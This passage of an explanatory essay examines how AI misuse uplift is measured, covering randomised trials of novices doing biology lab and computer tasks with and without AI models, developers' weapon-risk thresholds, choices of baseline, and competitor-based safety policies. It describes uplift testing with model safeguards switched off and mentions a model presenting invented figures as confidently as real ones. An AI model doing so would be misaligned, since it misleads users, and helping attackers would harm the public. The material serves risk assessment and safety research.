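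Suppose that 100 groups each make two attempts a year, that each attempt has the 3.1% chance of success from the five-step example, and that each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage without AI is about $6.3 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 7.8%, the expected damage is $15.6 million. If it also saves enough effort that each group makes three attempts a year, the expected damage is $23.3 million. An experiment that measured only the chance of success per attempt wouldn't detect the last increase, which comes from the effort saved.

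Murray and colleagues ask their experts for ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage. They also describe models that start from a hypothetical uplift. Researchers in one line of work, which includes *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), suppose, for example, that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could complete a difficult laboratory task. They then estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become.

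The results depend on the accuracy of the experts' estimates, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check them against. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. A numerical baseline makes some mistakes easier to find. If a model of cyberattacks predicts ten times the earlier damage and annual losses don't rise, its authors will know they have to revise it.

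## What trials of AI against internet search have found about misuse

Critics of the 2023 hackathon wanted to know how its participants would have done without a model. Researchers now usually address this kind of question with a randomised trial. They give all participants the same task and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be about equally skilled on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

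If 5 out of 50 people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 8 out of 50 succeed when they also have a model, the success rates are 10% and 16%, so the estimated uplift is 6 percentage points. The estimate applies only to that kind of participant, that task and the models available at the time of the trial.

Both groups can use the internet, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, people with AI models made fewer web searches than people without them. A trial therefore measures the effect of offering someone a model, including the effect of any searches they skip because they have it. That effect can be negative, as it was for the patients of the doctor who stopped ordering tests.

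### From written plans to laboratory work

Two trials in 2024 tested how well people could plan a biological attack. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the internet alone among 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which could have been due to chance. RAND, a research institute, found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with a model and plans made without one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both trials, reports mixed results from later trials with more capable models.

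*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used low-risk materials and a virus that can't replicate by itself.

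Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. They received only safety training and a statement of each goal, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The 76 people in the internet group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

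The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
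| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, so the models gave no statistically significant advantage on the main measure. There was no significant advantage on any single task either, though the result for growing cells came close to significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

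Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.025). But this was one of many comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

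### What the null result leaves possible

The result on the main measure is compatible with no gain, a small gain or a small loss. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, because only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the other group.

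Hong and colleagues report that the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the two rates. The models may have made no difference, or they may have doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, which would matter a great deal if an attack depended on these skills.

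Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to settle whether models improved success, because the tasks were harder than expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial still rules out some large effects. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. That expected gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the range above, so models of mid-2025 probably helped novices like these less than the forecasters expected. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers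 says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. Their statistical model allows for differences in skill between people and uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. If 12 people in 100 would succeed without AI, the central estimate implies that 17 would succeed with it, and the interval runs from about 9 to 31.

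The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It also describes a single task. The statistical model estimates that AI makes people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas cubing 1.42 would suggest almost three times as likely.

Gains on individual steps multiply fully only if the steps are independent and AI helps with all of them. In this trial, AI did not visibly improve the final result in assembling DNA. The tasks were not independent either. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the whole sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group would have managed both (0.12 × 0.18). In fact 6.6% did, which suggests that the same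 people tended to succeed at both.

Hong and colleagues found a more consistent advantage when they divided the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, all except the last step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. But it suggests that AI helped people get started, and some of them might have finished with more than eight weeks.

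### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't easily learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Someone who needs to know what healthy cells look like, or how to handle a sample without contaminating it, may learn more from watching an expert than from reading instructions.

Another explanation is that the participants did not use the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The models could have examined photographs of their work, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image. However, participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed in growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis.

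The models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise. On the DNA task, people with models ordered their first materials sooner than people without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined how much of the failure on the DNA task was due to bad advice by comparing participants' conversations with AI to their laboratory notebooks. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants with AI who ordered materials, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had ordered several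 pieces, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones.

By the new count, 33 of the 60 people who had ordered materials used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 60 succeeded, a 20% success rate at the practical stage. Among people who had planned the work correctly, the rate was as high as 41%.

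If all 60 had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway.

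The reanalysis matters for predictions about newer models. Better advice would change little if lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, but it could help novices much more if bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that future trials could find larger gains, but they tested the models' advice and did not repeat the laboratory work.

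### Tasks on a computer

People gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, including questions about laboratory methods and longer problems that required programming. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

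This trial and the laboratory trial used models from about the same generation, and both included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Differences between the models therefore probably don't explain why only one trial found such a large gain. But one ratio compares scores on questions, while the other compares the shares of people who completed a physical task. A ratio of 4.16 also doesn't show by itself how large the absolute gain was.

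A novice answering a question about laboratory work can copy the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out. In this trial, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so copying would in principle often have been the better strategy. An ideal recipient would have done at least as well as the model, so the novices gained less than they could have. They either failed to get the best answers from the models or made good answers worse.

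Novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts used the internet without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect skill alone. Because no experts used the models, the results also don't show whether experts gain less from AI than novices do.

The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons too. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions, and each worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, all with technical backgrounds, worked on the longer problems, usually one each. Participants knew whether they had AI, and most of those who answered the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for good work, so they had little reason to keep trying if the questions seemed hopeless without AI.

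For one group of problems, the researchers gave the novices the published paper the problems were based on. This probably reduced the measured gain, because a model might otherwise have helped them find the right paper.

Developers' tests of their models are similarly limited as evidence about laboratory work. METR notes that in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. A few months later, novices with access to o3 and other models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about what models can do. Recent improvements were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, but a higher score doesn't show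 how much a person would gain from using the model.

### Written plans and expert teams

Some developers run trials in which participants write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. These are quicker and safer than laboratory trials, but they don't test whether the plan would work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no trial of this kind for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with human participants in 2024.

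Zhang and colleagues describe the gains in Anthropic's trials as notable. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require them. The decision did not depend on showing that a novice with Claude could produce a weapon.

By 2026, Anthropic was also testing whether models could help people with more expertise. The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet, and it reports a significant gain from the model. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model, each combining a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high help with most parts of their plans, but reviewers found critical gaps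 in every plan. The card describes no comparison teams without the model, so the reported help is the teams' own estimate.

Another exercise had a beneficial purpose, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three general microbiologists and three specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. After 16 hours, two of the three general teams had outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic says this suggests access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

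The evidence for this is thin. If the six teams had finished in random order, general teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. With so few teams, specialists could still have had a real advantage that the results didn't show. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to check this estimate.

The chemistry reviewers found that Mythos 5 helped people more if they had more expertise. In the surveyor example, by contrast, an AI estimate was worth less to an expert because she had more evidence of her own. A possible explanation is that experts can correct errors that a novice would follow. According to the card, the model's protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them, and it presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. The expert's knowledge and the model's answer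 would then be complements, because the model provides ideas the expert needs, and using them safely requires corrections that a novice can't make.

When a novice can answer a question by copying the model, expertise is closer to a substitute for the model. A trial of novices therefore can't show how much the same model would help experts, or vice versa. METR's post notes that the Boston trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. It calls for researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams, which will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at a new problem is hard to define.

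### What developers conclude

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 meets this threshold, but it treats the model as if it does and applies the corresponding safeguards.

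A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross it, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thought the model was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors to replace most such specialists, but that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

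Only the second of these judgements is about marginal value to such teams. A model that replaces nobody may still help a capable team considerably, so the CB-2 judgement doesn't mean that Anthropic considers the added risk small for every attacker. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk from new weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model.

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, judging that it had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise.

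All of these are a company's judgements about its own products. They draw on expert reviews and automated tests as well as trials, because the trials are too small to settle the question by themselves. But Anthropic says which conclusions it finds uncertain and what the models did badly, so readers can at least see where they might disagree.

### What can bias a trial

The internet group may get help from AI without asking for it. Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, and AI tools have written some of the pages in the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, warns that this makes it hard to keep a control group free of AI. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search mode without them. Both trials therefore compared AI models with a version of the web that fewer people now use.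 Leaving the summaries on would probably have reduced the measured gain from adding a chatbot, but that gain would then have excluded the help AI gives through search.

Someone in the internet group may also break the rules by consulting a chatbot at home, or may hear what it said from a participant in the other group. In the Boston trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. But people may not admit to using AI, and any hidden use would make the models look less helpful than they were.

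A trial underestimates how much AI helps attackers if its participants use AI less well than real attackers would. All participants in the Boston trial had four hours of training in how to use the models before the researchers assigned them to groups. A person who has used AI every day for years might get more from it, and METR notes that others may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A trial held just after a model's release measures neither effect. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

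A longer trial would not necessarily find a larger gain. More time would also help the people without AI, as repeated attempts did in the five-step example, where the absolute gain grew but the ratio shrank. Even eight weeks, which is long for a trial, is short compared with the years an attacker might spend on a project. Two days is enough time to compare plans, but not to learn whether people could find and correct the mistakes in them.

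Motivation is also difficult to reproduce in a trial. The Boston participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, so they had reasons to continue when someone working alone might have given up. If AI's main effect is to persuade people that a project is feasible, a trial that pays both groups to attempt it will miss most of that effect. But a determined attacker may work much harder than any paid participant, with or without AI.

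Whether a trial should leave the model's safeguards on depends on its purpose. A trial without safeguards estimates what someone could gain if they stole the model or got round its restrictions. A trial with them estimates what ordinary users could get, although participants may be less persistent than attackers in evading refusals. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Hong and colleagues turned off the automated filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain their null result.

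The Boston trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. A success rate of 6% in the trial is therefore not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a dangerous virus. The trial also gives no evidence about whether AI would help more or less with the missing parts than with practical work.

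Almost all of this research uses small samples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers state clearly what size of effect their trial could detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power. That is a good way to discover why a model helps or fails, as the reanalysis of the DNA task did. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the gain is, which a description of ten people at work can't provide.

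### Trials and the pace of new models

The Boston trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR's post, and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. Participants received GPT-5 on the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so those who finished early used different models from those who finished late.

The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to assess models released in between. If a trial then found a larger gain than expected, the developer could strengthen the safeguards. This works only for models the developer still controls, because if people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't add safeguards to their copies after a worrying result six months later.

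There appears to be no published laboratory trial of a 2026 model, and even a clear result from one would not translate directly into a level of risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the Boston trial that found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of the risk varied notably less after they saw the Boston trial's actual results and one another's forecasts.

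## Which baseline to compare a model with

The Boston trial compared the AI models of 2025 with an internet on which the researchers had blocked AI. An attacker in 2026 also has older models and competitors' models, which stay available even if one developer withholds its newest. If both groups in a trial had those models, the newest one would probably add less than it would to an internet without AI.

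Evaluators use several baselines: no AI at all, the tools available in a fixed past year, the developer's previous model, or the models competitors offer now. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also lists human performance on the same task. Developers choose different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so two companies that both report a small marginal risk may mean different things.

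### One model measured four ways

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a company's network. With a new AI model and everything else now available, it would have a 20% chance of success. The table shows its chance without the new model. Each row adds a source to those in the rows above.

| Sources the group already has | Chance of success without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
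| Books, websites and a search engine without AI | 10% | 10 points |
| The AI models of 2023 | 12% | 8 points |
| The developer's previous model | 17% | 3 points |
| Competitors' present models | 19% | 1 point |

All four increases are correct. If the developer accepts an increase of up to 5 points, the model fails against the first two baselines and passes against the last two.

The group might have a 35% chance of success with a human specialist instead of any AI. The new model looks weak beside the specialist, but few criminals can hire one, so this comparison is a poor measure of how much the model would help them.

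The bottom row is the marginal value of the model to a group that has everything now available. It predicts that withholding the model would lower the chance of success from 20% to 19%. The top row measures how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, which legislators need to know when they write rules for every developer. Comparing a model with its predecessor can help a developer decide whether its old tests and safeguards are still adequate, but that comparison leaves out the 7 percentage points that earlier models had already added.

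A baseline from a fixed year is stable, but it gets harder to reconstruct as time passes. Nobody can give trial participants the web of 2021, and people who have used chatbots for years may have learned things from them that they can't set aside. Evaluators then have to estimate the baseline instead of measuring it.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, group baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the existing models that enable the most risk. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which type they use. The term "pre-AI" is also somewhat ambiguous, because capable chatbots already existed in 2023. In the example, the increase over a "pre-AI" baseline could be 10 points or 8.

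### Three models that do the same thing

Suppose three companies offer models that are equally useful to attackers, and having any one of these models available raises the risk of some harm by 4 percentage points. An attacker needs only one model, so the other two add no further risk. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would leave the risk unchanged, but withdrawing all three would lower it by 4 points.

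The credit each source gets depends on which one comes first, as with the householder's web search and AI answer. There are at least three ways to assign credit.

| Rule | Each model's share | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|---|
| Last-added: what the model adds to the other two | 0 | 0 |
| First-added: what the model would add alone | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value: the average over all orders | 1.33 | 4 |

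A model's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across the six orders in which the three models could arrive. Each model comes first in two of them, adding 4 points each time, and adds nothing in the other four, so its average is 8/6, or about 1.33.

Only the Shapley shares add up to the actual rise in risk, which makes them suitable for dividing a bill for damages or a limit on total risk. They don't predict the effect of any decision. If one company withdrew its model, the risk would not fall, and if all three did, it would fall by 4 points. The shares also shrink as more companies offer equivalent models. A fourth such company would reduce every share to 1 point, although none of the models would have become safer.

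Assigning the risk by date of release would put all 4 points on the first company and none on the others. Each company would then have a reason to wait for someone else to release first.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mines protected him, each can argue that he would have become ill even if it had. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because they don't require proof that the worker would have stayed healthy if that one mine had acted differently.

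The asbestos case also shows that first-added credit can understate a mine's share of the harm. If exposure at one mine is harmless but exposure at any two causes the disease, each mine's first-added and last-added shares are both zero. The Shapley value gives each mine a fifth of the harm, since a mine makes the difference only when it comes second of the five.

All these calculations assume that the other companies don't react, much as holding H fixed left out the doctor's decision to stop ordering tests. Suppose that when one of the three AI companies withdraws its model, there is a one in four chance that both of the others withdraw theirs in response. Withdrawal then lowers the expected risk by 1 point, compared with 0 for the last-added figure.

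*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a company's baseline should include the systems it expects its competitors to release. If three companies plan to launch in the same month and each includes the other two's systems in its baseline, each will calculate a marginal risk of zero. All three can then launch without safeguards, partly because each expected the others to do the same.

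### Many small steps

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 1 point over the models already available. If three companies each release three models a year, each adding 1 point, the rule allows every release, but the risk rises by 9 points a year. A developer could also split a model that would add 4 points into four successive versions that add 1 point each, and the rule would allow them all.

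Chen and Alaga warn that comparison with existing models could lead to this result, with each model looking safe because it adds little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. Using the developer's own previous model as the baseline has the same problem, because a single company can accumulate the same 10 points by itself.

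A fixed baseline would show how the increases add up. If the limit were 3 points above the risk without AI, the fourth release would exceed it. But the fourth developer could object that its model adds no more risk than each of the first three did, and that it is being punished for releasing later. Someone would have to decide whether the earlier developers must strengthen their safeguards so that the fourth model can stay within the limit. Another option is to limit how much the whole industry can raise the risk each year, which also requires someone to add up the increases.

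Chen and Alaga recommend less than either rule requires. They ask developers to specify which type of baseline they use, to be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Publishing both figures would take a developer little extra work once it has measured them, and readers could then see a 1-point increase over competitors' models next to a 10-point increase over a world without AI.

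### Baselines in companies' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, uses two baselines. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers models that other developers have released and how well those developers have protected them. A competitor's release can therefore affect whether OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient, but not whether its model reaches the threshold.

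A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

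In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the clause may be changed or removed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also combines a fixed year with a comparison to competitors. The CB-2 threshold, for new weapons, depends on what a team could "otherwise" do, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The comparison to competitors comes later, when Anthropic explains why it is going ahead despite the risk.

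A past year and a present without AI can be quite different baselines. Suppose AI capabilities used to advance by 10 units a year, and would now advance by only 5 without AI tools, but with the tools the rate is still 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than in the past. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that such a case would not cross its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold requires a doubling on both comparisons, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that is likely to accelerate further, and a steady trend might just continue.

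Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. These six were OpenAI, Anthropic and the four below, whose frameworks may have changed since then.

| Company | Date of the framework | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
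| Meta | February 2025 | The critical threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers whether the model adds materially to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Amazon's wording leaves open whether "existing tools" includes other AI models. Meta's wording, taken literally, has the problem of the three interchangeable models. The first could meet the critical threshold, but once the second arrived, neither would meet it, because the catastrophe could occur with the other one alone. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

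The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves a similar question open. It treats protecting a model from theft separately from making it safe to use. Williams and colleagues think a company may take open models into account when deciding how much protection from theft its own model needs, which makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. They found it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards on how people use its own.

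### The case for comparing with competitors

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

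A rewrite in February 2026 went further, dropping Anthropic's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

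The example of the criminal group in the first table gives this argument some force. Even perfect safeguards on the new model would lower the group's chance of success only from 20% to 19%, because the group could use a competitor's model instead. The safeguards might also turn away thousands of people with honest reasons to ask. A company that spends a year developing them might have prevented more harm by working on something else. Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable. They note that safeguards can be slow and expensive to build, although a good safety record can also attract customers and staff.

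Anthropic has attached conditions to its use of the argument. It must publish reports on the absolute risk from its models as well as the risk they add. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute where Williams works, describes these reports as a way for the company to signal its view of risk across the industry. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

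These conditions let outsiders see the reasoning but don't test whether it is right. Anthropic defines the comparison as accounting for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each of the three companies with interchangeable models could regard the risk from the other two as unavoidable, even though an agreement among all three could avoid all 4 points.

The policy makes two promises to delay, if necessary, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until, as far as it can judge, its safety matches theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor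 has weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic fears. Outside the two promises, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Those promises may soon matter. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably had not met it, with some uncertainty. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

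In a list that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. He is right about the commitments, but a company can still slow down without a promise. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But a voluntary delay can be shorter than the work requires, and nobody outside the company can make it delay again.

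### When weaker safeguards add risk

Before a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, it needs to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well the competitor has protected it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, even with full access to it. For other companies' models, it would often have to rely on published test results, which may exaggerate what a model can do. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret. If a company overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates its safeguards, lowering its own safeguards will look safer than it is, and commercial pressure also encourages the company to lower them.

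Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three and say there may be others. Attackers must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models.

The first two conditions repeat the distinction between information a person could find and information they would find. Suppose 100 groups each attempt an attack, and an AI model without safeguards raises a group's chance of success by 4 percentage points. A little-known competitor offers such a model, and 60 of the groups would use it. Another 25 have never heard of it or don't know what it can do, and 15 can't get it to run on their computers. These 40 groups use a well-known chatbot whose safeguards stop them from getting any help.

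The competitor's model is expected to lead to 2.4 extra successful attacks. If the well-known company removes its safeguards because an equally capable model is available anyway, the other 40 groups also gain 4 percentage points, and the expected number rises to 4. A company that compared only the models' capabilities would have predicted no change.

Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because different models can do more harm in combination than any of them could alone.

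Weaker safeguards can also spread. Suppose three companies' safeguards each stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and one company cuts its figure to 50%. If the other two need only stay more protective than the first, as OpenAI's condition requires, they can go down to 51%. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, might stop them if they could measure the risk. Williams and colleagues call such a decline a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

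A company that weakens its safeguards may also have a harder time in court. It once recognised the danger and guarded against it, so it can't easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Risks that add up

Models are interchangeable only for some kinds of misuse. With accidents, each company's users are exposed to that company's mistakes. If a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously harms one user in 100,000, a chatbot with 10 million users harms 100 of them. A second company with 20 million different users and the same poor safeguards harms another 200, and the first company's carelessness doesn't reduce that number.

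Williams and colleagues say that a regulator would hardly let an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is persuasive for accidents, since an airline's passengers gain nothing from another airline's poor record, but it is weaker for misuse, because an attacker can turn to another source.

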